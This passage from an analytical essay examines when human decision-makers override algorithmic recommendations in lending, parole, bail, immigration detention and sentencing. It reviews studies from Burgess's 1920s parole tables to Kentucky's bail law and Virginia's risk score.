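Two field experiments offer better evidence on when people should depart from an algorithm. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to score each customer and recommend a credit limit. From 30 November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

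The suppliers already had some freedom to depart from the recommendations, and their lending had differed from them by 62% on average. But many needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved, and the slider changed the figure in that report. Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations, mostly by making many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's.

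The whole improvement came from private firms without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Suppliers often knew these customers well. One customer had promised its supplier that it would pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms". The extra freedom made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

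When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider had more late payments than the control group. Their total orders also rose much more, so they may have accepted extra risk to win sales. The model was trained only to predict late payment, so a supplier who ignored it could have been making a sensible business decision. Two months is too short to tell whether the extra sales were worth the risk. (Costello was also on Credit2B's advisory board.)

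The second experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), had loan evaluators work with an algorithm that was already very accurate. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had and whether they could see the main factors behind a recommendation. In all four versions, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, according to the journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, describes the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The article's introduction credits the results to encouraging loan officers to question the AI, which is not what the researchers varied.

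Evaluators who could see the factors behind a recommendation didn't override the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more often right. Suppose the algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper and lists a steady income and low debts as the main factors. The mismatch suggests an error, and overrides prompted by such signs were much more likely to be right. They mostly approved good applicants the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Evaluators who overrode the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

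This partly answers whether an expert's good reasons for overriding a rule can be separated from ordinary inconsistency, a question Grove and Meehl left open. An evaluator can at least check whether the stated reasons fit the recommendation. The Zhejiang officers changed the terms of most loans, so their good changes were mixed in with many others.

### Hiring expertise back

The Zhejiang company removed its loan officers in 2021 and could hire experienced replacements two years later, without having to train beginners, because other lenders had kept employing loan officers. If most of its competitors had automated at the same time, it would have had far fewer experienced people to hire, as American car lenders did when underwriters were scarce.

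An officer hired from another bank may know how to question a shopkeeper about cash flow, but won't know which local families have always paid their debts. The new officers learned some of this from colleagues. One asked a customer officer, Ms Pan, about a borrower and their spouse because she had handled an earlier application from the spouse, and she said the couple were generally credible. A company that automates its decisions but keeps the staff who deal with customers may therefore lose less of this knowledge than one that dismisses those staff too.

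Chen and colleagues don't compare profits across the three periods, so we can't tell how much the Zhejiang company lost, whether the new officers are as good as the old ones, or whether either group did better than the AI alone. They left out loans from the second half of 2023 because officers probably needed time to learn to work with the AI, but those are the months when the cost of rebuilding would have been most visible. The 24 officers also had such similar backgrounds that the researchers couldn't test whether experience made a difference. And because officers read the AI's report before deciding, like judges who see a risk score before they rule, we don't know what they would have decided without it.

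The company could learn more by letting the AI alone decide a random share of applications, as the car lender did with its program. The company's loan officers have already helped with the selective labels problem by lending to people the AI would have refused. Those loans produced repayment records that the company could not have collected while the AI made every decision.

Responsibility for bad loans is also clearer than it was under the AI alone. A named officer has to explain each approval in writing, and since July 2024 has been paid less if too many borrowers default. But an officer who turns away a good borrower is unlikely to find out, because Chinese data protection law doesn't allow the company to keep information about rejected applications.

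## Parole: from board hearings to prediction tables

A parole board, like the Zhejiang lender, rarely learns whether the people it refused would have behaved well, and those people spend months or years longer in prison. In the 1920s, Illinois law gave prisoners indeterminate sentences, which left the date of release largely to the board. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, explain that the seriousness of the crime mattered less than what type of person the board thought the prisoner was, and whether he had reformed. A man it considered beyond reform could serve the legal maximum, sometimes decades, for a minor offence.

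In 1926, prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police searched his office and found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor appointed outside experts to review the system. One was Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, who sat in on a colleague's course in 1927 to refresh his statistics.

### Burgess's table

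Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment*. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his offence, age, work record and marital status, and for each fact checked which groups had broken parole less often than average. A man got one point for each of these groups he belonged to. Burgess then sorted the parolees by their points and counted how many in each band had broken parole. A clerk could apply this "experience table" to a new prisoner just by adding up his points.

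The speech *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) describes the table in use at Joliet prison, which covered 1,000 cases in nine groups. In the best group, 1.5% of men had broken parole, compared with 76% in the worst. Married men with steady jobs and clean records did well, and Burgess remarked that the statistics nearly always agreed with common sense. A steady worker was also more likely to be married, so he could earn two points for what was partly one advantage. Burgess didn't correct for this kind of overlap, though Fair Isaac's analysts later did.

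Illinois began using the tables in 1933 and employed a "sociologist-actuary" at each prison to apply them. The board might learn from the tables that 30% of men in a prisoner's group broke parole. It also heard from the prisoner and had a psychiatrist's report, the prisoner's criminal history and a parole officer's account of the job and home he would have on release. Burgess warned board members not to use the tables mechanically.

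By 1936 Burgess thought the tables had been shown to work. At one prison, violations were 40% below the predicted rate. This was partly because the board had released lower-risk prisoners, but after he corrected for that, violations were still 18.8% lower than predicted. He credited careful selection, better supervision and more effective policing. The table may also have overstated the risk. He had no figures on how the board would have chosen without the table, so the lower violation rate doesn't show that the table improved the board's decisions.

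### Hobos and ne'er-do-wells

Some of Burgess's 21 facts about each prisoner were moral judgments. One was the prisoner's "social type", with categories such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well. Somebody had to decide who was a ne'er-do-well before the statistics could show how often ne'er-do-wells broke parole. Burgess also included race or nationality, "mental age" and neighbourhood, and his private notes on neighbourhoods had a category for "negro neighborhoods". His former research assistant Clark Tibbitts built a table for another prison, with "white marks" for good signs and "black marks" for bad ones. A prisoner got a black mark for being black and another for coming from or returning to a black community.

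Stevenson and Cox argue that the method grew out of eugenic criminology. Eugenic criminologists believed that most crime came from people with inborn defects, whom the state should confine indefinitely, partly to stop them having children. On this view, parole boards needed a way to tell these "born criminals" from normal people who had lapsed into crime. Their strongest evidence is that nearly all the facts used in the score dated from before the man entered prison. Only his punishment record described his behaviour there, so the score could hardly measure reform. Burgess also belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and a textbook he co-wrote quoted a proposal to segregate "criminalistic" people, among others, during their reproductive years.

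The evidence about Burgess's purpose is weaker. Stevenson and Cox concede that most early writers on parole prediction didn't say they were looking for born criminals, and that eugenic beliefs were widespread among educated people in the 1920s. Burgess was best known for explaining crime by poverty and unstable neighbourhoods. In 1936 he wanted prisons to teach trades and parole boards to consider a prisoner's progress. Illinois also gave the predictions to parole officers, and Burgess described their job as preventing the predicted failures, which makes little sense if failure is inborn.

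*From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) traces prediction to a broader movement to fit punishment to the individual offender. The two accounts overlap, because eugenicists also wanted to diagnose individuals. But an author can include a man's lack of steady work in a prediction table without adopting any theory of why he offends. It may predict trouble because his town has no jobs. Stevenson and Cox don't think these origins settle whether courts and boards should use risk scores today.

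### The federal board's score

Illinois remained the only state with a parole prediction table until the 1960s. By 1970 every state and the federal government had indeterminate sentences. Critics complained that boards followed no stated standards and that similar prisoners therefore served very different terms. The federal board responded with written guidelines and the Salient Factor Score. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* describes them as part of an effort to "structure discretion".

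The board's researchers explain the score in *Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974). They followed 902 people for two years after their release from federal prison in 1970 and tested 66 variables. They kept nine, leaving out some that predicted well, such as arrests without a conviction, because using them seemed unethical.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | none 2, one or two 1, more 0 |
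| Earlier imprisonments | none 2, one or two 1, more 0 |
| Aged 18 or over at first commitment | 1 |
| Current offence did not involve car theft | 1 |
| No earlier parole revocation or new offence on parole | 1 |
| No dependence on heroin, cocaine or barbiturates | 1 |
| Finished high school or an equivalent | 1 |
| In work or full-time school for six months of the last two years | 1 |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | 1 |

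Hoffman and Beck kept Burgess's method of simply adding up points because earlier research had found that it predicted new cases about as well as more sophisticated methods. Those methods fit the original sample better, but partly by fitting chance patterns that don't recur in new samples. Clerks were also less likely to make mistakes with simple addition.

They checked the score on 1,581 other released prisoners. Success meant no new sentence of 60 days or more, no return to prison for breaking parole rules and no outstanding warrant for absconding.

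| Score | Prognosis | Success within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | poor | 55.4% |
| 4–5 | fair | 68.4% |
| 6–8 | good | 79.1% |
| 9–11 | very good | 91.2% |

The guidelines combined these four groups with six levels of offence severity. Each combination had a range of months that a prisoner would normally serve. The range was 12 to 16 months for a car thief with a very good prognosis and 55 to 65 months for an extortionist with a poor one. The most serious offences had no set range, because they were few and varied too much.

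Examiners could depart from the guidelines in two ways. If they thought the range was wrong for a case, they could go outside it if they explained why and another examiner approved. If they thought the score itself was badly wrong, they could use their own judgment of the risk instead, with a written justification. A prisoner with a poor score who had since become paralysed would be an example of the second case, similar to Meehl's professor with the broken leg.

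In 1977 the board cut the score to seven items, which are listed in *Salient Factor Score* (Hoffman and Adelberg, 1980). The board dropped schooling and plans to live with family, and most of the remaining items concern the prisoner's criminal record. Harcourt describes the same narrowing across American criminal law, from a man's family and neighbourhood to his past crimes.

### Predicting and punishing

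The federal guidelines used a score to predict how people would behave after release, and researchers could check it against what those people did. The guidelines also set the number of months to be served, but this was a decision about punishment, so no follow-up study could show that an extortionist with three points should serve 55 months rather than 35.

More than half of the people with a poor prognosis succeeded, but the board would normally hold them longer than others who had committed equally serious offences. Hoffman and Beck compare the score to a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. But an unnecessary year in prison is a far greater harm than carrying an umbrella on a dry day.

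In the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, Congress abolished parole release for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onward. Under the old system, a prisoner with a nine-year sentence might become eligible for parole after three years, and the board would choose the release date. After the change, the judge set the term and the prisoner served nearly all of it, without a board later checking whether he had changed.

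A new Sentencing Commission wrote guidelines for judges, again in the form of a grid, with 43 levels of offence seriousness and six categories of criminal history. The categories depended mainly on previous sentences. The Commission counted a defendant's record because it considered repeat offenders more blameworthy and because they were more likely to offend again. The argument from blame doesn't depend on prediction, so it would justify a longer sentence even for someone certain never to reoffend.

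Judges had to sentence within the grid's range unless a case had unusual features that the Commission had not adequately considered. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that these binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges could raise a sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they can choose a different sentence and explain why.

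Some states, including Virginia, use newer statistical risk tools in sentencing. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) calls this an "off-label" use, because the tools' creators warn that they did not design them to help decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. If a high score reflects unemployment and drug use, a probation office might help the person find work and treatment, while a judge might impose a longer sentence. Collins argues that using the tools in sentencing may increase imprisonment.

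### Machine learning in Pennsylvania

In 2008 and 2009, men on parole in Pennsylvania killed several people, including two police officers. The state reviewed its parole system and used federal money to develop machine-learning forecasts. For each prisoner, the program predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no arrest, and rated the reliability of its forecast as low, medium or high. Board members could weigh the forecast along with everything else in the file.

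Richard Berk, a criminologist who worked on the project, evaluated it in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016). In the second half of 2012, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing, mostly because of data delays. The split between cases with and without forecasts resembled random assignment, except that staff gave priority to people imprisoned for violence, who made up 54% of the cases with forecasts and 34% of those without.

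Among prisoners at their first hearing, the board released 62% without forecasts and 58% with them. Even when members couldn't see the forecasts, they usually released more of the people for whom the program predicted no arrest. The largest changes involved forecasts of violence. Among prisoners serving time for nonviolent offences, the board released 54% of those with a highly reliable forecast of violence when it did not see the forecast and 39% when it did. Among prisoners serving time for violence, highly reliable forecasts of violence made almost no difference, but when the forecast had medium reliability, the board released 61% if it did not see the forecast and 43% if it did.

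Berk also estimated how many individual decisions the forecasts might have changed. He trained a model on decisions made with forecasts and applied it to cases decided without them. The model's prediction differed from the board's decision for 17% of the people paroled and 48% of those refused. If the board paroled 62% of the people in these cases, the outcome would differ in about 29% of all cases. But his models misclassified about 30% of the board's decisions, so their ordinary errors could produce that many apparent changes. Berk warns against taking the percentages literally.

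To measure the effect on crime, he compared 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became widely available, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of an arrest fell by 19% for nonviolent crime and by 34% for violent crime. About 31% of people were arrested for a nonviolent crime before the change and 27% after it, while arrests for violent crime fell from roughly 3.3% to 2.3%.

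Those reductions are useful if the forecasts caused them, but that is uncertain because the overall effect on releases was so small. The board also received training on how to assess risk, which may have helped members use their old information better. Berk knew of no other change at the time that could explain the fall, but he notes in the published version, *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions* (Berk, 2017), that a reviewer suggested the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a package of prison and parole reforms that Pennsylvania adopted in 2012.

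### Low-risk prisoners in New York

New York's parole board had been denying parole to many prisoners because of their original crime, even when they seemed safe to release. In 2011 the state legislature told the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) examines the board's later decisions.

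They trained their own model instead of using the COMPAS scores. They built it from data on 4,168 men whom the board had released between 2012 and 2015, then used it to estimate the risk for those the board had refused. The two groups had similar predicted risks. In 2015 the board released about 20% of applicants. According to the model, the board could have released 80%, choosing those with the lowest predicted risk, without raising the arrest rate overall or for violent felonies.

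The obvious objection is selective labels, since board members may have refused men parole because of something alarming that the records omit. Laqueur and Copus checked this with 6,784 men who were refused parole but left prison when their sentences ran out, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well but underestimated arrests for violent crimes, predicting a rate of 9% when the actual rate was 11.7%. In a second test, on men released in 2017, when the board had become more lenient, it underestimated arrests overall but not arrests for violent crimes.

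Laqueur and Copus therefore repeated the calculation assuming that the men refused parole were twice as risky as predicted. The board could still have released 49% without raising the arrest rates. They also estimate that it could have eliminated racial gaps in release while keeping almost all of these gains.

These results don't show that the board was bad at judging risk, because the law also let it consider whether a prisoner had served long enough for his crime. Laqueur and Copus note that only about 1% of the men released after serving time for second-degree murder were arrested again for a violent felony, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. They take this as a sign that the board wanted retribution or feared a political backlash. But if the board released only the safest murderers, their low arrest rate partly reflects its good judgment. People serving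 time for murder also made up a larger share of releases (18%) than of refusals (13%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the board simply kept murderers in prison.

Laqueur and Copus cite more direct evidence for the complaint. A 2021 report by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, covered 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal. Most of the prisoners had low-risk COMPAS scores, and the board had refused them because of their original offence.

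### Expertise and cover

Parole boards seem to have had less expertise to lose than loan officers did. The introduction to *Selection for Parole* (Russell Sage Foundation, 1951), by the Illinois sociologist Lloyd Ohlin, calls earlier selection "often haphazard". The tables did not replace the boards in Illinois or Pennsylvania, where members could give the predictions as much weight as they liked. Pennsylvania's members apparently knew a good deal already, since their unaided decisions partly matched the forecasts. New York's board was much worse at judging risk. It refused four applicants in five, but the men it released had a three-year arrest rate of 31%, only slightly below the 35% that Laqueur and Copus estimate for releasing everyone.

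Boards have also used statistics to defend themselves. In 1936, Chicago newspapers ran editorials with titles like "Sloppy Parole", and Burgess said statistics were the only way he knew to answer a dramatic crime by a parolee. This fits Porter's theory that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their discretion. Pennsylvania's forecasts also followed killings that had embarrassed the parole system.

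Refusing parole protects a board from blame better than any score does. Burgess noticed that newspapers report parolees who commit crimes and ignore those who don't. If a board member releases a murderer with a low score and he kills again, the member may have to explain the decision, but a member who refuses him parole will probably never have to justify the extra years he serves. A score doesn't remove that incentive. New York's board had COMPAS, yet its release rate rose only from 18% to 20% between 2012 and 2015. The rate reached 31% in 2017 and about 43% in 2018, after newspapers had criticised the board and the governor had appointed six new members.

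## Kentucky and Virginia: judges who kept the final say

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. American judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. Like parole boards, bail judges risk more blame for a release than for a detention. Kentucky tried to make bail decisions more lenient by attaching a recommendation to a risk score, and Virginia did the same for sentencing. Both states left judges free to reject the recommendations.

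### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky had used some form of bail score since the 1970s, but not consistently. Its jails and prisons filled up in the 2000s and strained the state budget, and in 2011 the legislature responded with House Bill 463. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how bail decisions worked before and after the bill.

A pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed the defendant in jail and filled in a points-based checklist, mostly about earlier offences and missed court dates. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge decided in a few minutes.

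From June 2011, the call had to include the defendant's risk level. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

To follow this recommendation, judges would have had to release many more defendants without money bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants this way. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14.

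### How far judges followed it

The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the law in 2018. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) summarise the results in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal policy group. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. The release rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law.

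Release without money bail rose more, by 13 points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020). Presumably many of those defendants would otherwise have paid their bail, so the law saved them money but didn't change where they waited for trial. By early 2016 more than half of the 13-point increase had also disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

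The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation about two times in three. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants this way, and others almost none. Before the law, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than those in cities and suburbs, according to a passage from Stevenson's study quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

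Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of the resistance to politics. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters are more likely to notice a released defendant who commits a crime than a harmless one who stays in jail. In New Jersey, the governor appoints judges, and two governors in a row supported bail reform. The jail population there fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score. But New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time, so the comparison can't show that the method of choosing judges made the difference.

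### A recommendation without a new prediction

Albright examines the effect of the recommendation by itself. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and officers calculated it the same way afterwards. If recommendations affect decisions only by giving judges information about risk, this one should have had no effect.

Her alternative theory is that a recommendation to release changes judges' decisions by reducing the blame they expect if things go wrong. Suppose a judge sees a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested, and expects 50 units of blame if that happens. The expected blame from release is then 10 units. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and each detention brings the judge 12 units of milder criticism, so the expected criticism from bail is 6 units. The judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends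 release, so the judge can point to the recommendation if things go wrong. If that halves the blame to 25 units, the expected blame from release falls to 5 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the risk is still 20%.

Albright tested the two theories on about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She first compared defendants at low or moderate risk, who received the new recommendation, with those at high risk, who didn't. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a base of 31%. A general change in judges' attitudes would probably have affected high-risk defendants too. However, Kentucky had revised its scoring method in March 2011, so she had less than three months of decisions from before the recommendation was introduced to check for existing trends.

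The second comparison is between defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 gets the recommendation. Judges were already more lenient to people with 13 points before the law. They heard those defendants described as "moderate" rather than "high" risk, and people with 14 points were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Albright therefore measured how much the gap grew after the law. For reasons explained below, she did the same at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides.

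| Line | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate / high (recommendation on one side after the law) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low / moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Judges released only 16% of people with 14 points without money bail, so growth of 6.2 points amounts to an increase of nearly 40%.

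That figure may be too high, because the law also made officers state the risk level on every call. If some judges hadn't heard it before, part of the growth comes from the word "moderate" rather than the recommendation. The gap at the second line was 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. If so, the label accounted for at most 8.1 points at the upper line (6.5 divided by 0.8). The law introduced it in the remaining fifth of cases, which explains at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves at least 4.6 points, an increase of about 30%. Albright therefore puts the effect of the recommendation on these borderline cases at 30 to 40%. The estimates from before the law are imprecise, so the real uncertainty is wider than that range.

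She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge can see without a score that they are low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results fit Stevenson's. Albright's data end in mid-2013, before much of the drift back, and even after the rise from 31% to 46%, judges still rejected most of the recommendations. Her results also provide little evidence about accuracy. Leniency rose by 10 to 20 points at every score from 0 to 13, so the recommendation seems to have made judges more lenient in general without making them much better at telling defendants apart.

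### Is it really about blame?

Albright's evidence that the recommendation changed decisions is stronger than her evidence about why. She had no measure of the blame judges expected, and other explanations predict the same rise. Judges may have thought they should respect a policy the legislature had enacted. Or they may have followed the recommendation because it was easier, since they had to give a reason only when they departed from it, although a reason as short as "flight risk" takes little effort. Albright also cites a theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation changes what decision-makers prefer as well as what they believe.

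The recommendation could also have given judges new information. The risk levels ranked defendants but gave no probabilities, so a judge might have learned from the law that "moderate" was safer than it sounded. This can't easily explain the change for defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be safe.

Albright's support for the blame explanation is mostly anecdotal. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, some people called for a Milwaukee prosecutor to be removed, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. Researchers could also test whether recommendations have more effect on judges shortly before an election, when blame hurts them most.

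### Changing the recommendation at the immigration agency

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to advise officers on whether to detain immigrants who are facing deportation. The software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when the agency removed the release option. The agency said it wanted to bring its procedures into line with an executive order on border security, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). It had already removed recommendations for release on bond in about February 2015, according to a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020).

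*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compares decisions just before and just after the 2017 change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, but officers were only slightly more likely than before to override it. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone.

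Hausman acknowledges that, besides altering the recommendation, the agency changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. He can't separate the effects of these changes, so Albright's study is better evidence of what a recommendation does by itself, while Hausman's shows how much an agency can achieve by editing the whole tool.

In both cases, whoever writes the recommendation has a good deal of power. Kentucky's legislature could have set a cut-off of 2 on the same scores, which would have pushed judges to be harsher than they already were. It chose 14, in a statute that voters could read. ICE made its change in software, without similar public debate, and Hausman argues that agencies should make such policy changes openly.

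This power has limits, though. ICE officers overrode the old release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Officers answer to supervisors, and Hausman knew of no court where judges deferred to a score so completely. The direction of the advice probably matters too, since an official who releases someone against a recommendation to detain will look reckless if anything goes wrong, while detaining someone against a recommendation to release carries little personal risk.

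### Virginia's tick-box

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, its legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a score from the records of 1,500 offenders to predict a new felony conviction within three years, and courts statewide began using it in July 2002. The score covered people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud if they had no violent record and the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Its inputs included age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record.

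If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the judge saw a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front sheet of the guidelines. The alternative could be probation, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. The score itself was on the pages behind. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only added a permitted option, so a judge could still send a low-risk offender to prison for the usual term without explanation. In this respect Virginia required even less of its judges than Kentucky did.

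Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed sentences without reducing incarceration or detectably improving public safety. They reported in a 2019 working paper that offenders who just qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores, and the two effects cancelled out. The share of eligible offenders who avoided jail or prison, or got a shorter term, was 34% before the reform and 33% after it.

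If judges had imprisoned dangerous offenders in place of safer ones, crime should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones, before and after the reform, in about 64,600 cases. The article's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports an estimated increase of 0.8 percentage points in new felony convictions within three years, which could be due to chance.

### Why sentencing didn't get safer

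One possible reason is that the score was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a much more elaborate model, adding race and many other facts, but it reached only 0.591, so the commission had done about as well as it could. People convicted of minor nonviolent crimes resemble one another, which makes them difficult to rank by risk.

Stevenson and Doleac found that a jail or prison sentence reduced reconvictions for up to seven years after sentencing. This contradicts another possibility, that prison makes people more likely to reoffend and so undoes the benefit of locking up the riskiest people.

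They put more weight on a third reason, that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Young people reoffend most, so youth raised the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame. Among offenders with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders did. So a judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high score may still agree with the prediction.

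The reform still made sentencing harsher for young offenders. Relative to older offenders, their chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became 12% longer. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, those increases were 15 points and 53%. Judges therefore used their discretion to spare young offenders most of that increase.

Strict compliance would also have lowered the incarceration rate for eligible offenders, by about 7 percentage points if low-risk offenders heading for prison had received a year in jail instead, and by about 19 if they had served no time. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes the published article as finding "a small increase in recidivism" in the simulation. Strict compliance was therefore not plainly better than what the judges did, since it would have kept more people out of prison but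 slightly increased crime and treated young offenders much more harshly.

Other departures from the score are harder to defend. In the same comparison, black offenders got sentences about 12% longer than others. Judges may have known relevant facts that the data omit, but no established principle would justify the difference, as one does with youth. Racial gaps grew after the score was adopted in the courts where it had the most influence.

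Sentences for rape became shorter on average after Virginia introduced its other score, for sex offenders, even though that score could only make the recommended punishment harsher. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left it unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield". Several judges had told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. This supports Albright's account of blame, and the judges can't have been following a recommendation of leniency, because the tool never made one. But there were few sex offenders in the data, and judges may simply have learned that most sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

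### What the judges said

*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examined Virginia again using data from 2016, after the commission had raised the cut-off and revised the nonviolent score. The tool now rated 46% of eligible offenders as low risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence. Practice still varied widely across judges and court districts. Stevenson and Doleac had earlier found that the strictest judges diverted about a fifth of low-risk offenders, while the most lenient diverted almost 70%.

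Garrett and Monahan also surveyed the state's judges. A strong majority agreed that sentences for these offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a sizable minority disliked using the score to do it. One reported paying little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Judges had received almost no training in the tool. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges described themselves as very familiar with it, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar.

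A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge can't send a drug user to a treatment programme that doesn't exist, so some apparent overrides may not be real overrides. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that this explains much, because diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties, and they found no consistent regional pattern.

Judges relied on the score less over the years. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find it useful. Judges had little training, so some may never have learned what the score was for.

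### Discretion that is harder to see

About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed. A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the risk worksheet before sentencing, so both sides could bargain with the result in front of them. When a low-risk offender went to prison, the decision might therefore have been the prosecutor's, even though sentencing records would attribute it to the judge. About 30% of offenders who seemed eligible had no score on record, though this is partly because the researchers' definition of eligibility was too broad.

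Researchers who observe and interview court staff find similar gaps between official procedure and practice. Albright cites studies by Angèle Christin (2017) and Dasha Pruss (2023) that found a "decoupling" between how institutions expect people to use algorithms and how people use them. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that pretrial officers, who prepare the assessment before a judge is involved, also override its recommendations for personal, professional and organisational reasons. A judge who follows the officer's advice may therefore not be following the score.

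Judges can also use a score to support a decision they already want to make. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. They faced pressure to get through heavy caseloads and to follow the law under public scrutiny. If a judge mentions a high score when detaining one defendant but doesn't mention a low score when detaining the next, the judge will seem to rely on the tool to someone who reads only the first transcript.

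This makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Before the score was introduced, a defendant in Kentucky could blame the judge for a harsh decision. Afterwards, the officer, the legislature and the judge all contributed to the decision, and the recorded reason might be two words long. Courts have been reluctant to require fuller reasons. Garrett and Monahan describe a case from Harris County, Texas, where judges rejected as many as 66% of release recommendations. A federal appeals court found that the county's bail procedure violated the Constitution, but it refused to require written reasons for detention because the county would have had to write 50,000 opinions a year.

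### Expertise or habit?

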